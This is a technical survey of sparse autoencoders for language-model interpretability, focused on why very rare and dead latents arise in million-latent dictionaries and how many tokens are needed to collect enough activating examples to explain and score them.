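# Explaining very rare and dead latents in million-latent sparse autoencoders

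## Sparse autoencoders, latents and explanation scores

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. A single number in this vector seldom has a clear meaning. The SAE rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. A latent has a direction and an activation for each token, and the activation is zero on most tokens. The latent fires on a token when its activation is above zero.

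Researchers have found latents that fire on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in computer code and discussions of neuroscience. Nobody can inspect millions of latents by hand, so a second language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a short explanation. Automated tests measure how well the explanation predicts the latent's behaviour. In the widest dictionaries, many latents fire less than once in a million tokens, or never, so the second model has few or no passages to work from.

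### More concepts than dimensions

The case for a dictionary much larger than the activation vector depends on two hypotheses. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) adopted both in its study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Under the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks fit in more of these directions than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles.

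A space of *d* dimensions has at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of three colour features in two dimensions, where some of the directions must overlap. Overlap causes interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up part of any feature whose direction overlaps with it.

Sparsity keeps the interference tolerable. Suppose a network stores two concepts in a single dimension, one as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers. A readout that keeps positive values and sets the rest to zero (a rectified linear unit, or ReLU) recovers the first concept exactly whenever the second is absent. If each concept appears independently on one token in a thousand, both appear together on only one token in a million. In their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li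 and colleagues (2026) state that, for two features in one dimension, the share of variance a ReLU decoder fails to recover goes to zero as the features become sparser, while every linear decoder misses at least half.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small ReLU networks but cautioned that it was very unclear how far the result carries over to real ones. Shi and colleagues also describe concepts that no single direction captures, such as days and months, whose representations lie on circles in two-dimensional subspaces. They add that a wide dictionary supplies candidate directions but does not establish that the model uses them. They therefore call dictionary entries latents and reserve "feature" for what the model itself represents, though many papers use "feature" for both.

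### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries and computes an activation $z_i$ for each of $n$ latents, where $n$ is much larger than $d$. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its activation and adds up the results to give $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. The SAE is trained to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping few latents active. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of doing this.

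| | ReLU with L1 penalty | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$ | $z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}))$ |
| Decoder | $\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$ | $\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$ |
| Loss | $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ | $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$ |
| Active latents per token | varies; depends on tuning $\lambda$ | at most $k$, chosen in advance |

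Training learns the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$, and the columns of $W_{dec}$ are the latents' directions. The L1 term adds up the sizes of all the activations, so every active latent increases the loss, and $\lambda$ sets how much. The penalty also pushes activations towards zero even when the right latents are firing. Templeton and colleagues used the L1 form but multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of the latent's direction. Without that factor, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

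TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the others to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. Whether a latent fires on a token therefore depends on the values of the other latents. Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructs better than ReLU at equal sparsity, and that the gap grows with scale. Two common variants let the number of active latents vary from token to token. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU.

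### Width, L0 and density

A dictionary's width is its number of latents, including any that never fire. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, which some designs fix at $k$. A latent's density is the fraction of tokens on which it fires.

The densities of all the latents add up to L0, so the mean density is L0 divided by the width, and widening the dictionary at a fixed L0 makes the average latent rarer. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents (1M, 4M and 34M), each with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. The mean density is therefore below one in 3,500 tokens in the 1M dictionary and below one in 110,000 in the 34M one. If some latents fire more often than the mean, others must fire less often. "Rare" here means firing less than once in 100,000 tokens, and "very rare" less than once in a million.

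A latent is dead if it did not fire in a stated sample, and alive otherwise. Templeton and colleagues used a sample of 10 million tokens and found that most latents in the 34M dictionary were dead. Gao and colleagues adopted the same cutoff. Whether a latent counts as dead depends on the sample as well as the latent. A latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has about a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of that size, if its firings are independent.

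### Feature splitting

Widening a sparse autoencoder adds latents for new concepts and also produces finer versions of existing latents, which is called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in the 1M dictionary, two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M dictionary. Those in the larger dictionaries were each more specific than the original and close to it in direction. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in that neighbourhood of the 1M dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that, after a doubling of width, only about a third of the latents in the larger dictionary represented new concepts.

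Splitting is one source of rare latents, since each of the eleven narrower latents typically covers only part of what the San Francisco latent covered. It can also stop the remaining general latents from firing where they should. A latent for mathematics may stop firing on algebra because a narrower algebra latent fires there instead, and the training objective favors activating one latent over two. *A is for Absorption* (2024) named this feature absorption and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries.

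It is harder to tell whether the finer latents match distinctions inside the model. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two underlying features. A randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two latents. The loss can thus favour splitting features even when the data contain no finer distinctions, and a narrow latent's rarity is not evidence for or against its matching a distinction inside the model.

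### From activations to an explanation

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open-source pipeline that has become a standard way to explain large numbers of latents. They ran the model under study on 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public text collection, in 256-token sequences, and recorded where each latent fired.

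For each latent, they then showed an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 passages of 32 tokens on which the latent fired. Delimiters marked the active tokens, and a list after each passage gave their activation strengths. They prompted the model to describe the pattern concisely. They put the cost of explaining a million latents this way at $200.

The last step is to test the explanation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) treats an explanation as a hypothesis about a latent, to be checked on passages that weren't used to write it. In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues gave a scorer model the explanation, 100 activating passages and 100 non-activating ones. To choose the activating passages, they ranked candidates by activation strength and drew ten from each tenth of the ranking, so that weak activations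 counted as much as strong ones.

The explanation depends on which passages the explainer is given. For one latent, the passages that activated it most strongly led to an explanation about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, which scored 0.74 on the detection test described below. Passages from the whole range of activation strengths led to a broader explanation that also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, which scored 0.93. For another latent, the strongest passages worked better. They led to a clear explanation about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while a random sample led to a vague one about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. Over the whole test set, sampling across the range did slightly better than taking only the strongest passages.

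### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation in 2023 to score explanations of single neurons. A language model reads the explanation and predicts the activation on every token of a passage. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $\hat{a}_t$ and the true ones $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

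A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Simulation, which predicts every token, is expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimated that simulation on 100,000 latents with Llama 70B would cost $3,600, even with the cheaper of two methods, compared with about $600 to $700 for either of the two tests they proposed instead.

In detection, the scorer sees whole passages and judges which of them activate the latent. In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Both scores are the share of correct answers, so guessing scores 0.5 on average when there are equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. Randomly assigned explanations had a median score of 0.51 on both tests. For a 131,000-latent dictionary on Gemma 2 9B, the median scores were 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing.

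Different scoring methods can give very different results for the same latent. One explanation described verbs that link a subject to further information. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised the marked verbs, but 0.43 on detection, because such verbs occur in many kinds of passages. Another explanation, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, which required the scorer to predict where in the address the latent would fire.

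To compare the scores with human judgement, Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well explanations fitted passages on a four-point scale. The ratings covered 81 explanations and 700 passages, with at least five passages per explanation. Their Spearman rank correlation with the scores was 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection and 0.69 for fuzzing, which is decent agreement on a small sample. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators repeated the scorer's task on 30 latents. GPT-5-mini matched their predictions 97.3% of the time, and its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.74 with theirs.

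A score can agree with people's judgments and still change when it is measured again. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) rescored the same latents on two models while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. It measured reliability as how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between latents, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.5 is poor. When the explainer model changed, the reliability of detection scores was 0.75 and 0.85 on the two models, while that of fuzzing scores was only 0.30 and 0.13. When a new random sample of activating passages was used, the reliability of detection scores fell to 0.18 and 0.07. Averages over many latents changed much less, so an average over a few hundred latents is reasonable evidence for comparing groups, such as rare and common latents. The score of any one latent depends heavily on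 which passages were sampled.

Some fuzzing items can also be answered correctly without reading the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing items stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents. The site had cut its activating passages so that the strongest token was usually in the middle. A rule that ignored the explanation and answered yes whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code. In the few items where the rule gave the wrong answer, the language models rarely gave the same answer as the rule, so the finding is better evidence that the items were badly built than that the models used this shortcut.

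All three scores measure the quality of the explanation, whereas sensitivity is a property of the latent. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines it as the probability that a latent fires on texts similar to those that already activate it.

### The supply of activating passages

Every step of this procedure needs passages on which the latent fires. The explainer uses 40 and the scorer another 100, so a latent must fire in 140 separate passages from the 10 million tokens. That requires a density of at least one in about 71,000 tokens, or more if some firings share a passage. Ranking passages by activation strength and drawing ten from each tenth is impossible with only a handful. The sensitivity test doesn't use written explanations, but it starts from 15 activating examples, and Tian and colleagues excluded every latent with fewer than 15 in 2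 million tokens. A very rare latent yields on average fewer than ten passages from the full 10 million tokens, and a dead one yields none.

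## Counting dead and rare latents as dictionaries grow

A dictionary's width and L0 determine how often its latents fire on average. The number of latents too rare to explain also depends on how much firing rates vary around that average and on how many latents stop firing during training.

### Measuring density

To estimate the density of latent $i$, researchers run the model on $N$ sampled tokens and divide the number on which the latent fires, $c_i$, by $N$. If firings are independent, the estimate's typical relative error is $1/\sqrt{c_i}$, which is 10% for a latent with 100 firings and larger for rarer latents. If a latent fires once in 10 million tokens, the 95% confidence interval for its density runs from about one in 400 million to one in 1.8 million.

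The mean over a whole dictionary needs no such sample, because the densities add up to L0. If $p_i$ is the true density of latent $i$ and $n$ the width, then

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i = \frac{L_0}{n}.$$

This holds even if latents tend to fire together, because expectations add whether or not the events are related.

An illustrative dictionary with $2^{24}$ latents (16,777,216) and $k = 32$ has a mean density of $32/2^{24}$, or 1.9 in a million, so the average latent fires 19 times in 10 million tokens.

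Many public dictionaries are much denser than that. Neuronpedia lists one for Gemma 2 2B, from the Gemma Scope collection, with 1,048,576 latents and an average L0 of 107. Its mean density is about one in 9,800 tokens, or 1,020 firings in 10 million. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for the Qwen models, has widths from 32K to 128K and an L0 of 50 or 100, so the mean density is above one in 1,700 tokens in every SAE.

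### Why the typical latent is rarer than the mean

Gao and colleagues counted how often each latent fired over 15 million tokens. The logarithms of the firing densities were roughly Gaussian, and at fixed $k$ their peak moved towards lower densities as the dictionary widened. They also estimated each latent's importance to the reconstruction by its average squared activation, and the most common value of this estimate fell with width too.

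On an ordinary scale, such a curve has a long tail of common latents, which pulls the mean above the median. If the natural logarithm of density has standard deviation $s$, then

$$\text{median density} = \bar{p}\, e^{-s^2/2}.$$

The gap depends heavily on the spread. The table below gives the gap for the illustrative dictionary under three assumed spreads. A spread of a factor of ten means that one standard deviation multiplies or divides the density by ten.

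| Assumed spread | Median firings in 10 million tokens | Latents rarer than one in a million | Latents silent for 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 0% | about 0% |
| A factor of 3.2 | 10 | 51% | 3.5% |
| A factor of 10 | 1.3 | 81% | 38% |

With either of the wider spreads, only 1% to 2% of latents would reach the 140 firings that the standard explanation procedure needs. The last column shows that the usual count could classify a large share of a dictionary's latents as dead even if all of them could fire. These figures come from an idealised curve, and real dictionaries differ from it among both the most common and the rarest latents. Gao and colleagues found a few latents in their GPT-2 dictionaries that fire on 20% to 40% of tokens, including two that track position in the text. Their training method also acts on latents that stay silent for 10 million tokens, which makes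 densities much below one in 10 million less likely.

A latent can fire too rarely in the usual sample to be explained, even if it fired many times in training. Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, for 40 billion tokens. Over that many tokens, the average latent of the illustrative dictionary would fire about 76,000 times, and a latent with a density of one in 10 million would fire 4,000 times. Examples are scarce mostly because only 10 million tokens are set aside for explanation.

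The average latent gets fewer training examples as dictionaries grow. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge on GPT-4 rose roughly as $n^{0.65}$, more slowly than the width $n$. At fixed $k$, the number of times the average latent fires over a full training run therefore falls roughly as $n^{-0.35}$, so a latent in a dictionary 16 times wider fires about 38% as often over its run. Gao and colleagues noted that this trend must break at some width, because otherwise the number of tokens each latent learns from would approach zero.

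### Dead shares by width

Dead latents make up a large share of some of the widest dictionaries. The table gives the shares that Templeton et al. and Gao et al. reported, all measured across 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary | Width | Dead | Alive (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |
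| GPT-4, 16M | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

The 34M dictionary is eight times as wide as the 4M one but has only about 4.3 times as many alive latents. The extra 29 million latents added only about 9 million alive ones. The GPT-4 dictionary is half as wide as the 34M one but has more alive latents.

Gao and colleagues trained the GPT-4 dictionary with measures designed to keep latents alive. Without those measures, up to 90% of latents died, but that test used a dictionary of 2 million latents on the much smaller GPT-2, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 7% for GPT-4. The Claude and GPT-4 dictionaries also differ in design, since Templeton and colleagues used ReLU with an L1 penalty and Gao and colleagues used TopK. Still, the comparison shows that training tens of millions of latents doesn't have to leave 65% of them dead. Templeton and colleagues expected better training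 to reduce that share.

Later counts come from narrower dictionaries, where it is easier to vary one setting at a time. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, trained TopK SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B at three widths and three values of L0. They compared the residual stream, the running activation vector that each layer adds to, with the attention output, which is the part that a layer's attention mechanism adds. These are their dead shares at layer 15, again over 10 million tokens:

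| Activations | L0 | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 32 | 27.0% | 45.7% | 61.3% |
| Residual stream | 64 | 1.7% | 8.0% | 18.8% |
| Residual stream | 128 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Attention output | 32 | 68.7% | 79.9% | 87.2% |
| Attention output | 64 | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.4% |
| Attention output | 128 | 15.1% | 25.6% | 37.1% |

The dead share rises with width and falls with L0, as the formula for mean density suggests, but mean density alone does not determine it. An L0 of 32 with 16,384 latents, 64 with 32,768 and 128 with 65,536 all give a mean density of one in 512 tokens. In the residual stream, the dead shares at those settings are 27%, 8% and 0.4%. At that density the average latent fires about 19,500 times in 10 million tokens, so a short sample is unlikely to explain why 27% of latents never fired. Most of them probably failed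 in training. The dead share also depends on the layer. In the residual stream at layer 23, it was at most 1.4% across all nine settings.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports a more severe case of dead latents on layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, in runs of 50 million tokens. Tripling the width from 16k to 49k at the same L0 raised the dead share from 77.4% to 89.4%, so the number of alive latents grew by a factor of only 1.4. A 16k dictionary that scores latents by cosine similarity had a dead share of 28.2%, so it had more alive latents than the standard 49k dictionary. These runs were much shorter than the 800 million tokens that Wang and colleagues used for each SAE, and latents that are dead early in training sometimes revive later.

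### How the sample changes the count

A latent with density $p$ stays silent over $N$ independent tokens with probability $(1-p)^N$, which is close to $e^{-pN}$. For a density of one in 10 million, this probability is 90% over 1 million tokens, 37% over 10 million, and 0.005% over 100 million.

Real firings cluster, which makes a latent more likely to stay silent throughout a sample. A latent for an obscure chemical may fire twenty times in one article and then not again for millions of tokens. If firings come in independent groups of $m$ on average, the chance of silence is about $e^{-pN/m}$. With groups of five, the 37% chance of silence rises to 82%. Ten million tokens from many short documents therefore activate more latents than the same number from a few long ones.

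The choice of text matters as much as the amount. Paulo and colleagues counted how often latents fired in SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and averaged the results over layers. The last column of the table includes latents that never fired.

| Width | Text | Context length (tokens) | Never fired | Fired 200 times or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131k | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | 15% | 30% |
| 131k | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 | 5% | – |
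| 131k | The Pile, uncopyrighted part | 256 | 1% | 15% |
| 16k | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | – | about 10% |

The first row shows the setting used in their main pipeline, where nearly 20,000 latents in a 131k dictionary count as dead. In the same dictionary, only about 1,300 count as dead on the Pile, a text collection closer to the SAEs' training data. Lengthening the context to the 1,024 tokens used in training also made most of the silent latents fire. Some of those may respond to patterns too long to fit in a 256-token passage.

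Paulo and colleagues interpreted the difference between the 16k and 131k dictionaries as a sign that the wider one had learned more latents specific to its training data. Width alone explains part of that difference, since at equal L0 the average latent in the wider dictionary fires one-eighth as often. The change of corpus is better evidence for their interpretation because width and L0 stay the same.

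Two hundred firings in 10 million tokens is a density of one in 50,000, which is twice the cutoff for a rare latent (one in 100,000) and twenty times the cutoff for a very rare one (one in a million). Fewer than 60 latents are active per token, so the average latent in the 131k dictionary fires at most about 4,600 times in that sample. The 30% in the first row therefore fire far less often than average, and their dictionary is less than a hundredth as wide as the illustrative one.

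### Why latents die and how training revives them

When a latent doesn't fire on a token, its activation is zero, so no error signal from that token reaches its weights. A latent that never fires therefore can't learn a more useful direction by itself.

Gao and colleagues used two measures against this. The first, an auxiliary loss called AuxK, gives dead latents a task of their own. Training flags every latent that has been silent for a set number of tokens, typically 10 million. On each token, it takes the flagged latents with the highest values (typically 512 of them) and uses them to reconstruct the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ that the main dictionary left. If $\hat{e}$ is that reconstruction, the full loss is

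$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2, \qquad \alpha \approx \tfrac{1}{32}.$$

Flagged latents thus learn to represent whatever the alive ones miss. The extra computation is about 10%.

The second measure, tied initialisation, initially sets the encoder to the transpose of the decoder, so each latent responds to the same direction that it writes into the reconstruction. Training can then make the two directions differ. In tests on GPT-2, the number of dead latents rose early in training and then generally declined with either measure.

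AuxK works on latents that are already dead. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked why the same SAE configuration left almost no dead latents on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. They traced the difference to activation outliers: entries of the activation vector that are large and nearly constant across inputs. If $w_i$ is a latent's encoder direction and $\mu$ is the average activation vector, the value that decides whether the latent fires at the start of training is

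$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu).$$

The first term is the same for every input, and when outliers make $\mu$ large, it is much larger than the second. A latent whose direction points away from $\mu$ then has a negative value on every input and never fires. In a TopK dictionary, many latents with positive values are also dead, because the latents best aligned with $\mu$ have the $k$ largest values on every token.

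Simon and colleagues measured the severity of outliers by $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each entry. For randomly initialised latents, they derived the share whose value is never positive over $N$ inputs:

$$P = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100,000 inputs, $C$ is about 4.26. The formula gives almost no such latents at $\gamma = 1$ and 30% at $\gamma = 8$. Raising the sample to 10 million inputs lowers the 30% only to about 26%, so a larger sample does little to bring these latents back, unlike latents that are merely rare. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents dead for this reason and 0.89 with the share that lost the competition for the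 top $k$.

Training can revive these dead latents, but slowly. Latents that lost the competition revive as the dominant ones shrink. Latents whose values are always negative revive only after the SAE's offset ($b_{pre}$) has learned $\mu$, and AuxK does not speed up that learning. In artificial data with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million training steps.

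Mean-centring removes the problem at the start by subtracting $\mu$ from the activations or, equivalently, setting the initial offset to $\mu$. It cut the share of latents dead at initialisation from 83% to almost zero on ESM3, a protein model, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. Evo1, a genomic model, was the exception among the models' middle layers, with 73% of latents still dead at initialisation and about 58% after training. Four of Evo1's 4,096 principal directions carry 99% of the variance, and latents not aligned with those four rarely reach the top $k$. Rescaling the data so that all directions had equal variance brought the dead share to zero.

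This mechanism probably explains few of the dead latents in the widest language-model dictionaries. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, and centring made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia, where $\gamma$ is low. Gao and colleagues' standard setup started the offset at a central point of the data, but up to 90% of latents still died in their GPT-2 test without the other measures to prevent dead latents.

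Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between dead latents and low-dimensional activations in language models, but leave the causal mechanism open. Attention outputs vary mostly within a limited set of directions, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, compared with about 90% for the residual stream. Randomly chosen latent directions fit such data poorly. Wang and colleagues instead initialised the latents within the directions that the data use, and changed the optimiser to update only latents that had just fired. Together, these changes reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1% in a dictionary of 1 million latents trained on attention outputs.

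### What revived latents represent

A low share of dead latents means that most of the dictionary is in use. Shi and colleagues note of the 7% dead share on GPT-4 that it takes separate evidence to show that the active latents match features of the model.

In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, AuxK reduced the number of dead latents in a dictionary of 32,768 from about 16,100 to 55, nearly doubling the number alive, but reconstruction error fell by only 3.4%. In wider dictionaries, their own initialisation left more latents dead than AuxK did but gave better reconstructions, and they concluded that latents revived by AuxK contribute little to reconstruction. The revived latents may still be meaningful, because a latent that fires once in a million tokens can't reduce the average error by much, even if it represents a real concept perfectly.

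Artificial data give a more direct test, because the true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a benchmark with 16,384 such features in 768 dimensions and trained several kinds of SAE on it. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick active latents one at a time to fit the part of the input that earlier latents left unexplained, reconstructed the data well by exploiting overlap between features, without learning the features themselves. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) also tested matching pursuit against known features. The matching pursuit SAE had only two dead latents, but it recovered the features less accurately than the paper's own method, which had one dead latent in a comparable run.

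Language models have no list of true features to check latents against, so researchers have to read the passages on which latents fire. Wang and colleagues rated 50 random latents from a standard dictionary and 50 from one trained with their initialisation, without knowing which was which. On a scale from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern with no exceptions), the average was 3.52 for the standard dictionary and 3.54 for the other. Keeping many more latents alive did not visibly lower average quality, though samples of 50 could miss a modest difference. There is also no separate score for the rarest latents, or for those that standard training would have left dead.

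## Collecting enough activating examples

The usual sample of 10 million tokens contains too few firings to explain the rarest latents. To find more, researchers can process more text, choose text in which a latent fires more often, or generate text that may activate it.

### The token budget

Suppose a latent has density $p$ and its firings are independent. On average, $T$ tokens then contain $pT$ firings. Setting this equal to $N$, the number of firings required, gives

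$$T = \frac{N}{p}.$$

| Density | Average firings in 10 million tokens | Tokens for 15 firings | Tokens for 200 firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 | 100 | 1.5 million | 20 million |
| One in a million | 10 | 15 million | 200 million |
| One in 10 million | 1 | 150 million | 2 billion |

Two hundred firings would be more than enough for the standard procedure's 140 passages. Because the actual count varies by chance, processing the number of tokens in the table gives about a 50% chance of reaching 200 firings. Processing 12% more tokens raises that chance to about 95%.

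One pass over the text collects examples for every latent at once, so the number of tokens needed depends on the rarest latent of interest. Two billion tokens is 200 times the usual sample, but only a twentieth of the 40 billion tokens Gao and colleagues used to train their largest dictionary.

### Clustered and duplicated firings

Collecting $N$ distinct examples for a latent that fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens takes more than $N/p$ tokens, because many firings don't provide a new example. Firings tend to cluster in the same article, and a latent for a four-token phrase may fire on all four tokens. If each document that activates the latent contains $m$ firings on average, finding $N$ such documents takes $Nm/p$ tokens. With five firings per document, finding 200 documents for a one-in-a-million latent takes 1 billion tokens instead of 200 million.

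Duplicated text adds to this. Web collections can contain many copies of the same licence notice, product description or news story. If each relevant document appears $r$ times on average, the budget becomes

$$T = \frac{Nmr}{p}.$$

With two copies of each document, the same latent needs 2 billion tokens.

Duplicates can also inflate scores. If the explainer sees one copy of a passage and the scorer sees another, an explanation that fits only that passage can score well. Two passages from the same article can have a similar effect. Removing near-duplicates and then assigning each whole document to either the explainer or the scorer would prevent this, but it would leave fewer examples for the latents that already have the fewest.

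### Processing more of the training text

Running the SAE over more of its training corpus requires no guess about what a latent represents, and it samples the kind of text on which the latent learned to fire. *Automated Interpretability*, the documentation for the library behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, recommends at least 10 million tokens. Some studies use far fewer. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) collects examples from 768,000 tokens (6,000 sequences of 128). A latent that fires on one token in a million would fire 0.8 times in that sample on average.

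The amount of computation depends on both the language model and the dictionary. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter on each token, or 18 billion for a model with 9 billion parameters. If its activation vectors have 3,584 entries, the encoder of the illustrative dictionary with $2^{24}$ latents adds $2 \times 3{,}584 \times 2^{24}$, or about 120 billion, operations per token. A GPU that sustains 200 trillion operations per second would take about 2 hours to process 10 million tokens and 16 days to process 2 billion.

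At $3 an hour, the longer run would cost about $1,200. Scoring all 16.8 million latents with the detection test would cost about $99,000 at the rate Paulo and colleagues estimated for Llama 70B.

Researchers who only want an average score can sample a few hundred latents. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, each latent's activation can be computed separately, so the encoder can skip the latents outside the sample. In the example above, this shortens the 2-billion-token run to about 50 hours. This doesn't work for TopK SAEs, where whether a latent fires depends on the activations of the other latents.

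### Keeping a running sample for each latent

Storage can become a problem in long runs because the library's standard procedure saves activations along with their locations. With 32 active latents per token, a run of 10 million tokens produces 320 million records, or 3.2 gigabytes at an assumed 10 bytes per record. A run of 2 billion tokens produces 64 billion records, or 640 gigabytes.

Most of these records belong to common latents that already have plenty of examples. Reservoir sampling avoids the excess by keeping at most $R$ firings per latent. It stores the first $R$ firings. When firing number $c$ arrives, with $c > R$, it stores the new firing with probability $R/c$ and deletes a randomly chosen old one to make room. An earlier firing was in the sample with probability $R/(c-1)$ and survives this step with probability $(c-1)/c$, so

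$$\frac{R}{c-1} \times \frac{c-1}{c} = \frac{R}{c}.$$

Every firing so far therefore has the same chance of being in the sample. With $R = 200$, the samples for the illustrative dictionary take up at most 34 gigabytes, no matter how long the run is. If a latent has fired fewer than 200 times, its sample includes every firing.

A random sample of a common latent's activations will usually miss the strongest ones, so procedures that show the explainer the strongest activations also need a separate short list of them for each latent. Accepting only one activation per document would keep a single long article from filling the sample.

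### Using longer contexts

Some latents respond to patterns that span hundreds of tokens, so more text cut into short pieces won't activate them. Longer contexts made most of the silent latents fire in Paulo and colleagues' Gemma dictionary. With a fixed number of tokens, though, longer contexts may cover fewer documents, which reduces variety.

The explainer may also need to see more context. Tian and colleagues cut each example to the activating token plus ten tokens on either side, and kept only latents that still fired on at least 90% of their shortened examples. This excluded 51% of the latents they checked in Gemma Scope dictionaries of width 65,000 and 79% in those of width 1 million. The excluded latents had enough examples, but too many of those examples stopped activating them when shortened. Paulo and colleagues found that modest changes to the length of the passages shown to the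 explainer made little difference to average scores, so the problem may be serious for some latents without affecting the average much.

### Choosing text from the right domain

Suppose a latent fires only in one domain, which makes up a share $s$ of the corpus. Its density within the domain is $p/s$, so the token budget falls from $N/p$ to $sN/p$. For example, a latent with an overall density of one in 10 million might fire only in immunology papers. If those papers make up 0.1% of the corpus, 2 million tokens of immunology contain as many firings as 2 billion tokens of general text.

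*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) applied this idea to latents in Llama 3.2 1B that respond to particular languages, using activations collected from datasets covering 15 languages. Explaining and scoring 540 latents with GPT-4.1 cost about $50, of which $45 was for scoring.

This approach requires a good guess about the domain. A latent's first few firings may suggest one, but text from that domain can't show where else the latent fires, so the explanation may be too narrow. Keeping some general text in the scoring sample would help catch this.

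The choice of corpus can also change a latent's score. Van der Ben and colleagues explained and scored the same latents on four corpora. The reliability of detection scores across corpora was only 0.15 on Pythia-160M and 0.41 on Apertus-8B. Some of this variation may reflect real specialisation, since a latent for program code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, both general corpora. Average detection scores on Pythia varied much less, from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four.

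### Specialized sparse autoencoders

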